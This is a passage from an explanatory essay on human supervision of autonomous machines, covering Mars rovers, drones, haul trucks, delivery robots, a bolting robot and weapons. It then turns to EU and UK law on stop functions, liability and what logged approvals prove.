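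NASA's summary describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners" and mentions no corrections. It also says Claude used the same images as human planners do, which is hard to reconcile with the missing ground-level pictures. Anthropic's account is more informative about the human review, although the company has an interest in how well its product did. In that account, reviewers caught something because they had a view that the planner lacked. The simulation could have replaced the reviewers at that spot only if its terrain model included the ripples in enough detail.

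Two successful drives show that the combination of planner, simulation and reviewers can work. They provide little evidence of how good Claude's routes would be without review, and no one compared those routes with ones that people drew for the same ground. The engineers expect to halve their planning time. If they do, checking will take up a larger share of the remaining work, and a reviewer who has seen many good routes may be tempted to hurry it, even though nothing on Mars forces them to.

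### Several drones per pilot

Drones have almost no communication delay, but a drone in the air can't wait indefinitely. US law is based on the assumption that a person watches each one. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Part 107* (2025) covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight without binoculars, though an observer may do the watching. Nobody may fly more than one drone at a time. The pilot has final authority over the flight and must be able to direct the drone.

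These limits make sense for filming a roof but not for inspecting a disaster area that stretches for dozens of miles, an example from CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Until the rule takes effect, operators need individual permission to fly out of sight.

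They often get it as a waiver from Part 107. However, the FAA will not waive the line-of-sight rule for flights that carry other people's property for pay, according to the eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver*. Companies that deliver parcels need an air carrier certificate as well as an exemption or waiver, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*.

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the drone company Zipline allows one pilot to fly up to 10 drones out of sight until July 2027. The company programs the routes before take-off, so any approval of the plan comes then. During the flight, the pilot mostly watches for trouble. Each drone needs a separate flight termination system that can bring it down safely inside the operating area if the main controls fail. Observers must watch the airspace for at least 2 miles around each drone. Flights must end as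 soon as it is safe if another aircraft enters the area or the satellite positioning signal fails.

Ten drones can all need attention at once, for the same reason that Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers 2 miles in about 64 seconds. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to redirect each drone, only four will have new instructions when the helicopter arrives. The waiver requires a combined system for controlling and monitoring the drones. A single command that lands or diverts all of them would solve this problem, but it would also cause some unnecessary landings.

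The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, a delivery company owned by Alphabet, allowed up to 50 drones per pilot for three months in 2025. It also included a small approval gate, which required the drones to fly to set waypoints and hold there until someone confirmed by eye that they were in the right places. Both waivers allow a pilot to fly several drones at once only where access is restricted to people taking part in the operation. The legal limits of 10 and 50 drones therefore apply only to controlled sites and are poor evidence that one person could supervise that many above a town.

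If Zipline's pilot loses the link to a drone, the drone must follow a preset route to regain it. If that fails, the drone follows a procedure from the company's application. Many drones fly home when they lose contact, but the FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information* warns that the direct way home may pass over people or endanger other aircraft. Both waivers require the return flight to stay inside the approved area. Someone should therefore check the response to a lost link before take-off as carefully as the outbound route, because nobody can correct it while the link is down.

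Part 108 would make the human role more distant. Under the proposal, as summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators with larger or riskier fleets would appoint flight coordinators to oversee the drones and intervene when needed. The coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate, and the FAA would decide case by case how many drones a company could fly at once. The drones would have to automatically detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. According to Ryan, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to the drones in some areas. That seems optimistic, because small drones are hard to spot from a cockpit. The FAA reopened comments on this right-of-way provision in January 2026.

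The proposal is stricter about records. Operators would log each flight's path and the names of its assigned staff, and report lost links to the FAA. This would make it easier to identify who was supervising a drone when something went wrong, though that person might never have looked at its route.

### Tractors and haul trucks

A tractor in a fenced field is one of the easiest robots to supervise. John Deere announced a driverless version of its 8R tractor in 2022. The farmer takes it to the field, sets up the job and starts it with a swipe on a phone. Six pairs of cameras cover the surroundings, and a neural network checks each set of images for obstacles in about a tenth of a second. If it finds one, the tractor stops and sends pictures to the farmer, who decides what it should do next.

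The tractor uses management by consent, and the main drawback of that design, the delay while the machine waits for an answer, hardly matters here. If the tractor stops six times in a ten-hour day and the farmer takes ten minutes to answer each time, it loses an hour of work but hurts nobody. The designers can therefore accept many false alarms and set the detector to be very cautious. But if the detector misses a person lying in tall crops, the tractor will not send the farmer a picture to check.

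In mines that use driverless haul trucks, which can weigh almost 400 tonnes when loaded, software assigns each truck a route, and control room staff monitor the whole fleet without approving every trip. People who work near the trucks have an all-stop button, carried on them or fitted in their vehicle, that sends the driverless trucks a radio command to halt. A truck also stops if it loses its wireless connection.

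With a button that stops many trucks, a frightened person does not have to work out which one to stop. But the button also interrupts production far beyond the danger, so a worker who is unsure may hesitate to press it. Mine managers who want people to use the button have to accept false alarms without blaming anyone.

The button also can't shorten the braking distance. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 69 metres to brake. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the system takes another half a second, the truck travels 33 metres before braking starts, so it stops after about 103 metres. An automatic stop removes the person's reaction time but would still need 78 metres. Most of the slow forklift's stopping distance in the earlier examples came from the human delay, but most of the truck's comes from its speed and braking, so keeping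 people off the haul road does more good than a faster button.

People who share a road with driverless trucks also need to know the trucks' planned paths. In 2014 a driverless truck collided with a manned water cart at an iron ore mine in Western Australia. The state's mine safety regulator found that the cart's driver had not known the truck's planned path. A stop button is little help in such a case, because the driver has no reason to press it until the truck starts to turn. A display showing the planned path would give nearby drivers more warning, even if they could not approve the path.

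### Delivery robots in Seoul

Sidewalk delivery robots use remote staff much as robotaxis do, except that the staff often drive the robot themselves. Robots in Seoul complete 99.2% of their route alone, according to one widely repeated figure. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, traces the figure through The Korea Times to Woowa Brothers, which operates the robots for its delivery service Baemin. It is the company's own tally after two years of commercial service, and no independent study appears to support it.

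The percentage refers to distance, which makes the robots look more independent than a count of interventions would. On a 1.5-kilometre delivery, 0.8% of the route is 12 metres, about the width of a road. The figure would fit a service in which a person steers the robot across one street on every trip, or one in which a person makes a much longer correction on one trip in fifty. If a robot stops to request permission to cross and then crosses by itself, the human decision adds no distance. The published figures also don't establish the claim in Rojas's headline that staff steer the robot through every crosswalk.

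Woowa Brothers also reported that interventions per delivery had fallen to about one-eighth of their original number, and that one operator now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The fan-out formula gives a rough check on these claims. An operator who is fully busy with two robots spends one minute helping for each minute that a robot works alone. If the robots then work eight times as long between interventions, the operator can supervise nine. Starting from three robots, the same calculation gives 17. For one operator to supervise more than 20, interventions must also have become shorter, or operators must have had spare time at the start. Either is plausible, since people probably watched the first robots more closely than necessary.

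According to Rojas, the American company Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 robots, announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut interventions by a third and raised speeds in crowded places by more than 50%. Fewer interventions can mean that the robots handle more situations well, or that they fail more often to ask for help when they need it. Readers can't tell which from the number of interventions unless the company also reports collisions and complaints for the same period.

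A Serve sidewalk robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles. The company said that no remote operator was driving, and that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had made the robot block him instead. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported that another company's robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road. Stopping is usually safe for a sidewalk robot, which is light and slow, but one that waits on a kerb ramp for a remote person can put someone else in danger. The robot should therefore clear the ramp before it asks for help.

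### Approving each step of a repair

Factories and nuclear facilities can give the supervisor much more control, because the robot often stays in one place and the job has clear stages. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* describes an arm that tightens the clamp between two pipes. The robot approaches the bolt, locates it, fits the tool over it, tightens it, loosens its grip and withdraws. After each of these six steps, a person checks the result and either lets the robot continue or makes it repeat the step. After a fault, the robot returns to its last known safe state and can then try again or hand over control.

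Where faults are rare, step-by-step approval could save a lot of time compared with full remote control. Six approvals per bolt, at an assumed 3 seconds each, would add 18 seconds to a task that earlier autonomous systems completed in about 5. At the JET fusion facility, operators who steered the robot throughout took a median of 163 to 240 seconds per bolt, depending on their experience.

To test what happens when an approval fails, the team gave the robot a bolt position that was wrong by 4.3 centimetres and had the operator accept it. The operator then noticed the error on the camera while the arm was moving, stopped it and fitted the tool by hand. The test shows that interruption can give an operator a second chance after a bad approval. It does not show how often a person would miss such an error, because the researchers had planned this one.

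In another test, the powered bolt driver had failed and the same experienced operator had to tighten the bolt by remote control. The operator succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, but in the other the arm hit itself. The screen showed the arm's full posture, but the operator was apparently watching the bolt. Taking control took 3 to 10 seconds, which is acceptable for a stationary arm but would be far too long for a car.

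Some of the best protection in these experiments needed no human decision. All 20 trials with a misaligned tool and a rigid arm ended in a safety stop. When the software let the arm give way on contact, none of 20 trials did, and the peak force fell from 163 to 50 newtons. The arm also holds its last commanded position if communication fails. These features limit the damage from a misplaced tool even if the supervisor hasn't noticed it.

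The operator judges a finished bolt by its torque and appearance, but a joint that passes both checks may still leak. Returning to the last safe state works only while the damage is reversible. The robot can lift a badly placed tool off a bolt, but it cannot repair a stripped thread. The researchers simulated the camera system that would locate the bolt, so they have not yet tested the complete robot.

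### Weapons

The time available and the harm waiting can do vary more with weapons than in any other application. A team planning an attack on a bridge may have days, while a ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and the ship is not safe if they do nothing.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining what is appropriate. It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people sometimes describe it that way. The directive also distinguishes between weapons by what the operator does.

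- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon does the same, but an operator can step in and halt its attacks.

The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive's strictest approval requirement therefore applies to the type of weapon, while commanders and designers decide how closely a person must examine each target.

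During use, operators also need understandable controls and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or seek further input. The original 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be unable to choose new targets by themselves if the communication link failed.

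If an operator doesn't respond in time, a weapon that needs approval for each target holds its fire, while one supervised by veto shoots. Suppose a ship's radar detects eight missiles 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to approve each shot can approve only five, and the other three missiles get through. With a veto, the defence system fires at all eight by itself. But if one of the eight is actually a friendly aircraft, the system will shoot it down unless the operator notices and objects within seconds.

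Both arrangements have failed in practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Army of None* (Paul Scharre, 2018) reports that a Patriot crew fired at the Tornado after the system wrongly identified it as an enemy missile. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. With so little time and no independent view of the aircraft, their approval added little protection. The unit that hit the F/A-18 was operating in automatic mode, according to Scharre.

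The main argument for having a person approve each attack is that people can recognise things the weapon's software was never built to detect, such as a soldier trying to surrender or a military-looking truck carrying refugees. Approval also limits how quickly one software error can spread. A thousand weapons with the same faulty classifier can repeat a mistake before anyone understands it, but a person checking each target may notice the pattern after a few. An attack is also irreversible, so a veto after launch is useless unless the operator can still divert or disarm the weapon.

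Supporters of autonomy answer that requiring approval gives an advantage to whoever can jam the radio link. Some drones in Ukraine partly avoid this problem. The operator selects a target while the link still works, and the drone then guides itself over the last few hundred metres. A human still approves the target, but the operator can no longer cancel the attack if a civilian walks into view. As with the forklift, the approval can become outdated, but here the consequences are much worse.

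Another objection is that human judgment in war is often bad. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because a machine need not fire early to protect itself. His argument would be strong if realistic tests showed that a weapon distinguished civilians from fighters more reliably than trained people do. No military has published such evidence, and an enemy who knows how the weapon's classifier works has a strong incentive to deceive it.

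Approval can also become a formality. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing intelligence officers, that some of them spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Israel's military disputed the description of the system and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the report is accurate, a rule that required only human approval would have changed nothing. A useful rule would have to specify what the person must see, how much time they get and whether they can refuse.

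The case for individual approval is strongest for planned attacks in places where civilians may be present, since the attack can usually be delayed or called off. It is weakest for a ship under missile attack, where a veto combined with strict limits on where and at what the system may fire probably protects more people. Many cases fall between these two. For an air defence unit near a busy civilian flight path, for example, the choice depends on how reliably the system can tell an airliner from a missile.

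### The designs side by side

| Robot | What a person approves | Time to decide | Robots per person | Safe state | If the link fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robots | A row of stitches, an implant position or the outline of a cut | Minutes before the start, seconds during the operation | One | Usually a pause, if the tool is not holding or piercing tissue | Seldom relevant, because the surgeon is nearby | Trials on models, animals and patients, which rarely isolate the approval |
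| Road vehicles | Some proposed paths, and answers to the car's questions | Seconds | About 43 Waymo cars per agent on duty in February 2026 | Stopped away from traffic | The vehicle continues alone or pulls over | Company letters, recalls and accident investigations |
| Mars rovers | The whole route | Hours | A team for one rover | Standing still, while power lasts | The rover follows its stored plan within onboard limits | Operating records, including two AI-planned drives |
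| Drones | The route, before take-off | Seconds if another aircraft appears | Up to 10 or 50 on restricted US sites | Landing in a clear area | A preset route to regain contact, then a preset procedure | Waivers, with few public results |
| Driverless tractors | The job, and what to do after a stop | Minutes | Not published | Standing still | It can wait in the field | Manufacturer's descriptions |
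| Haul trucks | The operating area and rules, not each trip | Seconds to press all-stop | A control room for the fleet | Standing still with the brakes on | The truck stops | Regulators' incident reports |
| Delivery robots | Help at difficult places | Seconds to minutes | More than 20 in Seoul | Standing still, clear of kerb ramps | Not published | Company figures |
| Bolting robot | The result of each step | As long as necessary | One | The last safe position | The arm holds its last commanded position | Laboratory tests with one operator |
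| Weapons with approval of each target | A target or a specific group | Seconds to days | Varies | Usually holding fire | No new targets, under the 2012 directive | Accident inquiries and disputed reports |
| Weapons with a veto | Activation and limits | Seconds | One crew for many targets | None during a missile attack | Varies by weapon | Accident inquiries |

Two comparisons explain most of the differences between these designs. The first is between the time a person needs to respond, including any communication delay, and the time before harm occurs. A person has too little time to respond when a rover is about to slip into sand, a haul truck is heading towards someone or a ship is under attack, so these systems need an automatic response.

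The other is between the harm from waiting and the harm from a wrong action. The rover and the ship's defence system both react faster than their supervisors can. The rover still waits hours for people to check its route, since it loses only part of a day if nobody approves it. The defence system may fire without any human check, because the ship may sink if nobody approves a shot. Communication delay by itself therefore doesn't justify leaving people out of the decision. The distance to Mars rules out live control but leaves plenty of opportunity for careful approval.

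The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on how safely the robots can wait for help. A tractor can wait in an empty field until someone is free, but ten drones running low on battery need attention quickly. A high ratio may therefore reflect excellent software or just robots that can safely stay parked for a while. This means that Woowa Brothers' 20 robots per person and Waymo's 43 cars per person are not comparable measures of autonomy, and neither ratio is a sensible target for surgical robots.

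The table also shows more detailed evidence for the bolting robot than for weapons, where mistakes can do far more harm. Evidence on the bolting robot includes trial-by-trial success rates and measured handover times, although the worst it can do is ruin a clamp. A wrong approval for a weapon can kill hundreds of people, but most of what the public knows about supervisors' decisions comes from inquiries into the ones that went wrong.

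## What the law requires and who is held responsible

A rule about a supervised robot can require that a person be able to stop it, that a person approve what it is about to do, or that someone be held responsible for the harm it causes. Lawmakers often call all three "human oversight", but a robot can meet one requirement without meeting the others. A driverless haul truck, for example, stops when someone presses an all-stop button, but nobody approves its next trip. European and British law mostly requires a way to stop the machine and someone to be responsible for harm, and seldom requires approval. Many of the newest rules had not taken effect by early December 2026.

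### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the *provider*, usually the developer, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That wording allows for robots whose safe state is not standing still.

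The article doesn't require a robot to wait for approval. It requires approval only before anyone acts on a match from software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match, with exceptions for some police and border work. A surgeon's right to override a robot's plan is weaker than an approval requirement because it helps only if the surgeon has enough time to use it.

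Article 14 also requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement will probably achieve little by itself, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

These duties were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems that the Act lists by their use must comply from 2 December 2027.

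The same law removed machinery from the products that Article 14 covers directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement, and the AI Act excludes purely military systems. Of the robots compared earlier, surgical robots are therefore the main ones that Article 14 will cover directly.

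Even a surgical robot may not have to meet the new rules for years, because a model that reaches the market before August 2028 can stay on sale without complying as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

The AI Act also gives duties to users. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. But Article 26 is not on the list of articles that the Commission must carry over into machinery law, so a factory's duty to appoint a competent robot supervisor will depend mainly on workplace safety law.

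### Supervisors of mobile machines

According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the older Machinery Directive. Its most detailed rules on supervision cover mobile machines that work without constant attention from an operator, such as driverless forklifts. Where relevant, these machines need a *supervisory function*, which the text published by EUR-Lex (2026) defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information and gives limited orders.

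- The supervisor can use it only to start or stop the machine or to move it to a safe position and state.
- These orders work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
- The machine cannot operate while the function is inactive.

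A remote start can serve as a simple approval gate, but the list of permitted orders does not include choosing a different route. A supervisor who wants a forklift to avoid a flooded lane might need a separate control system, unless the authorities interpret the list broadly. One forward-facing camera, like the one that feeds the forklift's tablet display, would probably not meet the requirement for a "complete and accurate view".

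The regulation requires the machine to perform its safety functions without relying on the supervisor, even when it is following a remote order. If a supervisor restarts a tractor without noticing a child in front of it, the tractor still has to protect the child. Every such machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles. Some must do both, and emergency stops are only a backup.

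Another clause requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation not lead to hazardous situations. Approving a bad plan without checking it seems to be such an error, since people have often done so in experiments. On this reading, a manufacturer could not satisfy the regulation by showing that an attentive supervisor would have rejected the plan. No court has ruled on this because the regulation does not yet apply.

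Designers must also avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, tell operators what it is going to do and why. This would give a supervisor something to check, but the requirement doesn't make the robot wait for an answer.

These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, but a user who changes the machine can take them on. According to Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*, anyone who modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and so creates a hazard or increases a risk, counts as a manufacturer. A warehouse that removed a forklift's approval gate to speed up work could therefore become responsible for assessing and certifying the altered truck.

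### What the robot standard adds

ISO 10218 turns these general duties into specifications for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into production lines, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. Following the standard is voluntary, but robots that comply with it are legally presumed to meet the EU requirements it covers.

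According to IBF Solutions, the EU granted this status to the 2025 edition on 7 September 2026, but under the Machinery Directive, which expires in January. Manufacturers will need to check that the standard also has this status under the new regulation.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the previous edition of the standard required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. According to IBF Solutions, an emergency stop, which a person triggers, needs performance level c by default. A protective stop, which a sensor or guard triggers, needs the stricter level d, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The stricter level makes sense because the protective stop is the main protection and the emergency stop is the backup.

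Designers can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The weakest robots, which are unlikely to injure anyone seriously, form a new Class I and usually need only level b. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard also requires a lockable selector that allows only one operating mode at a time. A technician can then lock a robot in manual mode to keep a colleague from switching it to automatic.

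None of the functions in IBF Solutions' table requires a person to approve a plan. According to ISO, Part 1 also excludes medical, military, airborne and space robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public. Compliance with Part 1 therefore shows little about a surgical or delivery robot.

### Who answers for a self-driving car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility before a crash instead of leaving it all to the courts afterwards. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that is safe only when a person is watching and ready to take the wheel therefore doesn't qualify as self-driving.

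| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | A company of good repute and financial standing, such as the manufacturer | Keeping the car capable of driving itself safely and legally |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take control but is not controlling it | A driver's other duties, but not how the car drives itself |
| Licensed operator | A company that oversees journeys without a user-in-charge | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |

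The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. This immunity does not cover the user's own condition, so being drunk could still be an offence. It also ends if the car issues a *transition demand*, the Act's term for a request to take over, and the time allowed runs out.

If the car allows ten seconds for the user to take control, the user is still immune when it breaks the speed limit after eight seconds but can be liable when it does so after twelve. However, the car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and the user stays immune if the offence results from the car's failure to do that. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took more than twenty seconds to take control, though not in an emergency. The Act requires the government to aim for a period long enough for the user to prepare and take control.

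Under the criminal liability provisions of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a defendant who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car handled their lack of response badly, they need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the argument beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence will probably be the car's data, which the company is likely to hold.

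Regulators can demand that data. They can also require a company to take reasonable steps to make its workers available for questioning, even those with no other connection to the UK. This could include a remote assistant abroad who gave a car the wrong answer.

Little of this protects anyone yet, because the government can't authorise vehicles until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that full implementation is due in the second half of 2027. Permits for automated passenger services came earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). A separate British law from 2018 makes insurers largely responsible for compensation, as Shoosmiths' *Automated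 Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes.

### When an approved plan causes harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for some defects that appear after the sale, such as those caused by an update they control. Victims have not had to prove negligence since the original directive of 1985, although *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* (Singh, 2026) describes this as a change. The bigger change is that a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

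Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. Suppose a forklift's defective planner proposes a route through a walkway, a supervisor approves it, and the forklift injures a visitor. The loss is €200,000, and a court considers the supervisor 30% responsible. The visitor can still claim the full €200,000 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover €60,000 from the supervisor's employer, if national law allows it. If the forklift injures the supervisor instead, the supervisor's own carelessness can reduce the compensation.

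A surgeon's approval should work in the same way in the EU, since the surgeon is a third party in the patient's claim against the manufacturer. The approval can still help to show whether the product was defective. If the robot clearly displayed an implant in the wrong position and the surgeon accepted it, the fault may lie with the surgeon alone. But the approval is little evidence if the plan left out the danger, as in Honl and colleagues' hip trial, where the approved plans did not cover the muscles around the joint.

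American law gives the surgeon's judgment more weight. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. But in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about an operation with a da Vinci robot, Washington's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot. It therefore ordered a new trial, although a jury had found for the manufacturer.

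A manufacturer's liability also depends on how its device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that have received the FDA's full premarket approval. Most surgical robots have not, so their manufacturers are more exposed to such claims. If the FDA puts more autonomous robots in its highest risk class, their manufacturers could face a harder approval process but fewer lawsuits.

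### Control, blame and oversight

These laws identify someone who must pay or can be prosecuted, but they don't settle whether that person had any real control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

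On this account, a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A forklift that slows down near pedestrians responds to its supervisor's reasons even without a command. A supervisor who approves plans without understanding the robot doesn't provide control.

One objection is that people's reasons conflict. A warehouse manager wants the forklift to work quickly while a pedestrian wants it to keep its distance, and the tracking condition does not determine whose reasons it should follow. Another objection is that perhaps no single engineer understands a large learned system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Defenders can reply that an organisation can meet this condition by training someone properly and giving them authority over how the robot is used. That seems right for a forklift with a limited job, but it is less convincing for a robot whose behaviour in new situations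 surprises its own developers.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for an accident involving a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The Tempe crash, after which prosecutors charged only the safety driver, fits her description well.

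But the Tempe driver had also neglected her job of watching the road. If supervisors never faced consequences, some would take less care. A person's responsibility should match what they could realistically have done, and the company should be responsible for the rest. The UK's immunity for users-in-charge partly achieves this. It would not have helped the Tempe driver, because her job was to monitor the car and intervene at once, which means the car was not self-driving under the Act. Test drivers could therefore still be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

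In 2022, Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that such rules make faulty systems seem acceptable and shift the blame to frontline staff. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better systems can be harder to supervise, because people who trust a system notice fewer of its failures, and that the Act's Article 14 does not address this.

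Supporters of oversight can answer that imperfect checking may still be better than none. A supervisor who catches half of the harmful plans prevents injuries, as long as the company does not use the supervisor as an excuse to run a worse robot. Also, Green's evidence comes from software that advises officials, whereas engineers can measure whether a robot's stop button works.

Green's argument is stronger against approval gates than against stop functions, because no quick test can confirm that a supervisor has good judgment. He proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that their form of oversight works and to let the public review the evidence. A similar rule for robots would be reasonable. A company that cites human approval as a safety measure should have to publish how many bad plans its supervisors catch. The machinery rules are less vulnerable to his criticism than Article 14,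 since they require the machine to be safe even when the supervisor makes a mistake.

### What a logged approval proves

Suppose a forklift hits a worker, and its log contains the entry "User 14 approved plan 882 at 10:42:07". This entry proves only that the software received an approval from User 14's account. The company may present it as proof that a person accepted the route, but someone else may have been using the tablet, or the forklift may have changed its plan a minute later.

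The entry also doesn't show what the person saw. If the screen displayed the route without the walkway it crossed, the approval isn't evidence that the person agreed to cross the walkway. In the Austin school bus case, the public similarly knows the agent's answer but not the reason for it. An investigator would need the picture as it appeared on the screen, including its resolution, delay and any warnings.

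Review time is easier to measure. If plan 882 appeared at 10:42:04 and the supervisor approved it three seconds later, they didn't have time to check a route with twenty turns. A longer interval doesn't prove that the supervisor checked the plan, because they may have spent the time on another forklift, so the log should also include the other requests that were waiting. A supervisor who handles 300 plans in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each, before subtracting breaks and other tasks.

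The hardest question is whether the supervisor could have refused the plan. The screen may offer only "approve" and "shut down", the software may propose the same route again after every rejection, or a manager may reprimand people who cause delays. Any of these would weaken the claim that the supervisor freely accepted the plan, and none would appear in an ordinary log.

A long record of approvals can show more about how carefully a supervisor checked plans than a single approval can. Suppose a supervisor approved 3,000 plans without rejecting any, and a later audit found visible faults in 30 of them (1%). Someone who catches 80% of such faults would have rejected about 24 plans. The chance of rejecting none would be almost zero, so this supervisor was almost certainly not checking to that standard. If the audit had found only one faulty plan, the chance of missing it would be 20%, and the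 lack of rejections would be much weaker evidence. The unbroken run of approvals is also evidence against the employer, who could have noticed it months earlier.

To support an accountability guarantee, a record needs to cover all of these points.

| Question | What the record should contain | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A personal login, and the person's role, training and authority | Whether someone else used the login |
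| What did they approve? | The exact version of the plan, its limits and when the approval lapsed | Whether they understood it |
| What did they see? | A copy of the display, with the alternatives, warnings and sensor data behind it | Whether they looked at the important part |
| How long did they have? | When the plan appeared, the deadline, the time of the answer and the other requests waiting | How they used the time |
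| Could they refuse? | The options on screen, what followed earlier refusals, and any work targets | Informal pressure from managers or colleagues |
| What did the robot do? | Its movements, later changes to the plan, and any stops or overrides | Causes that its sensors did not measure |
| Who answers for it? | The organisations responsible for the design, the operation and the supervisor's working conditions | How a court will divide the blame |

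Someone other than the supervisor's employer should be able to check that nobody has altered the record, because the employer may benefit from blaming the supervisor. A detailed record also puts the supervisor under surveillance, so there should be limits on using it for routine discipline.

Current law requires much less. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it requires the log to identify the people who checked a result only if the system does remote biometric identification. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to enable recording of safety-related decisions by certain self-evolving machines, and this data must be kept for one year. Records of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years. The only stated purpose of both sets of records is to show authorities that the machine complies with the regulation.

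An injured worker may need the same data for a claim. The Product Liability Directive generally allows three years to bring one, counted from when the victim knows of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Manufacturers have to keep the decision data for only one year, so they could lawfully delete it before the worker brings a claim. A worker who expects to make a claim should therefore ask soon after the accident for the data to be preserved.
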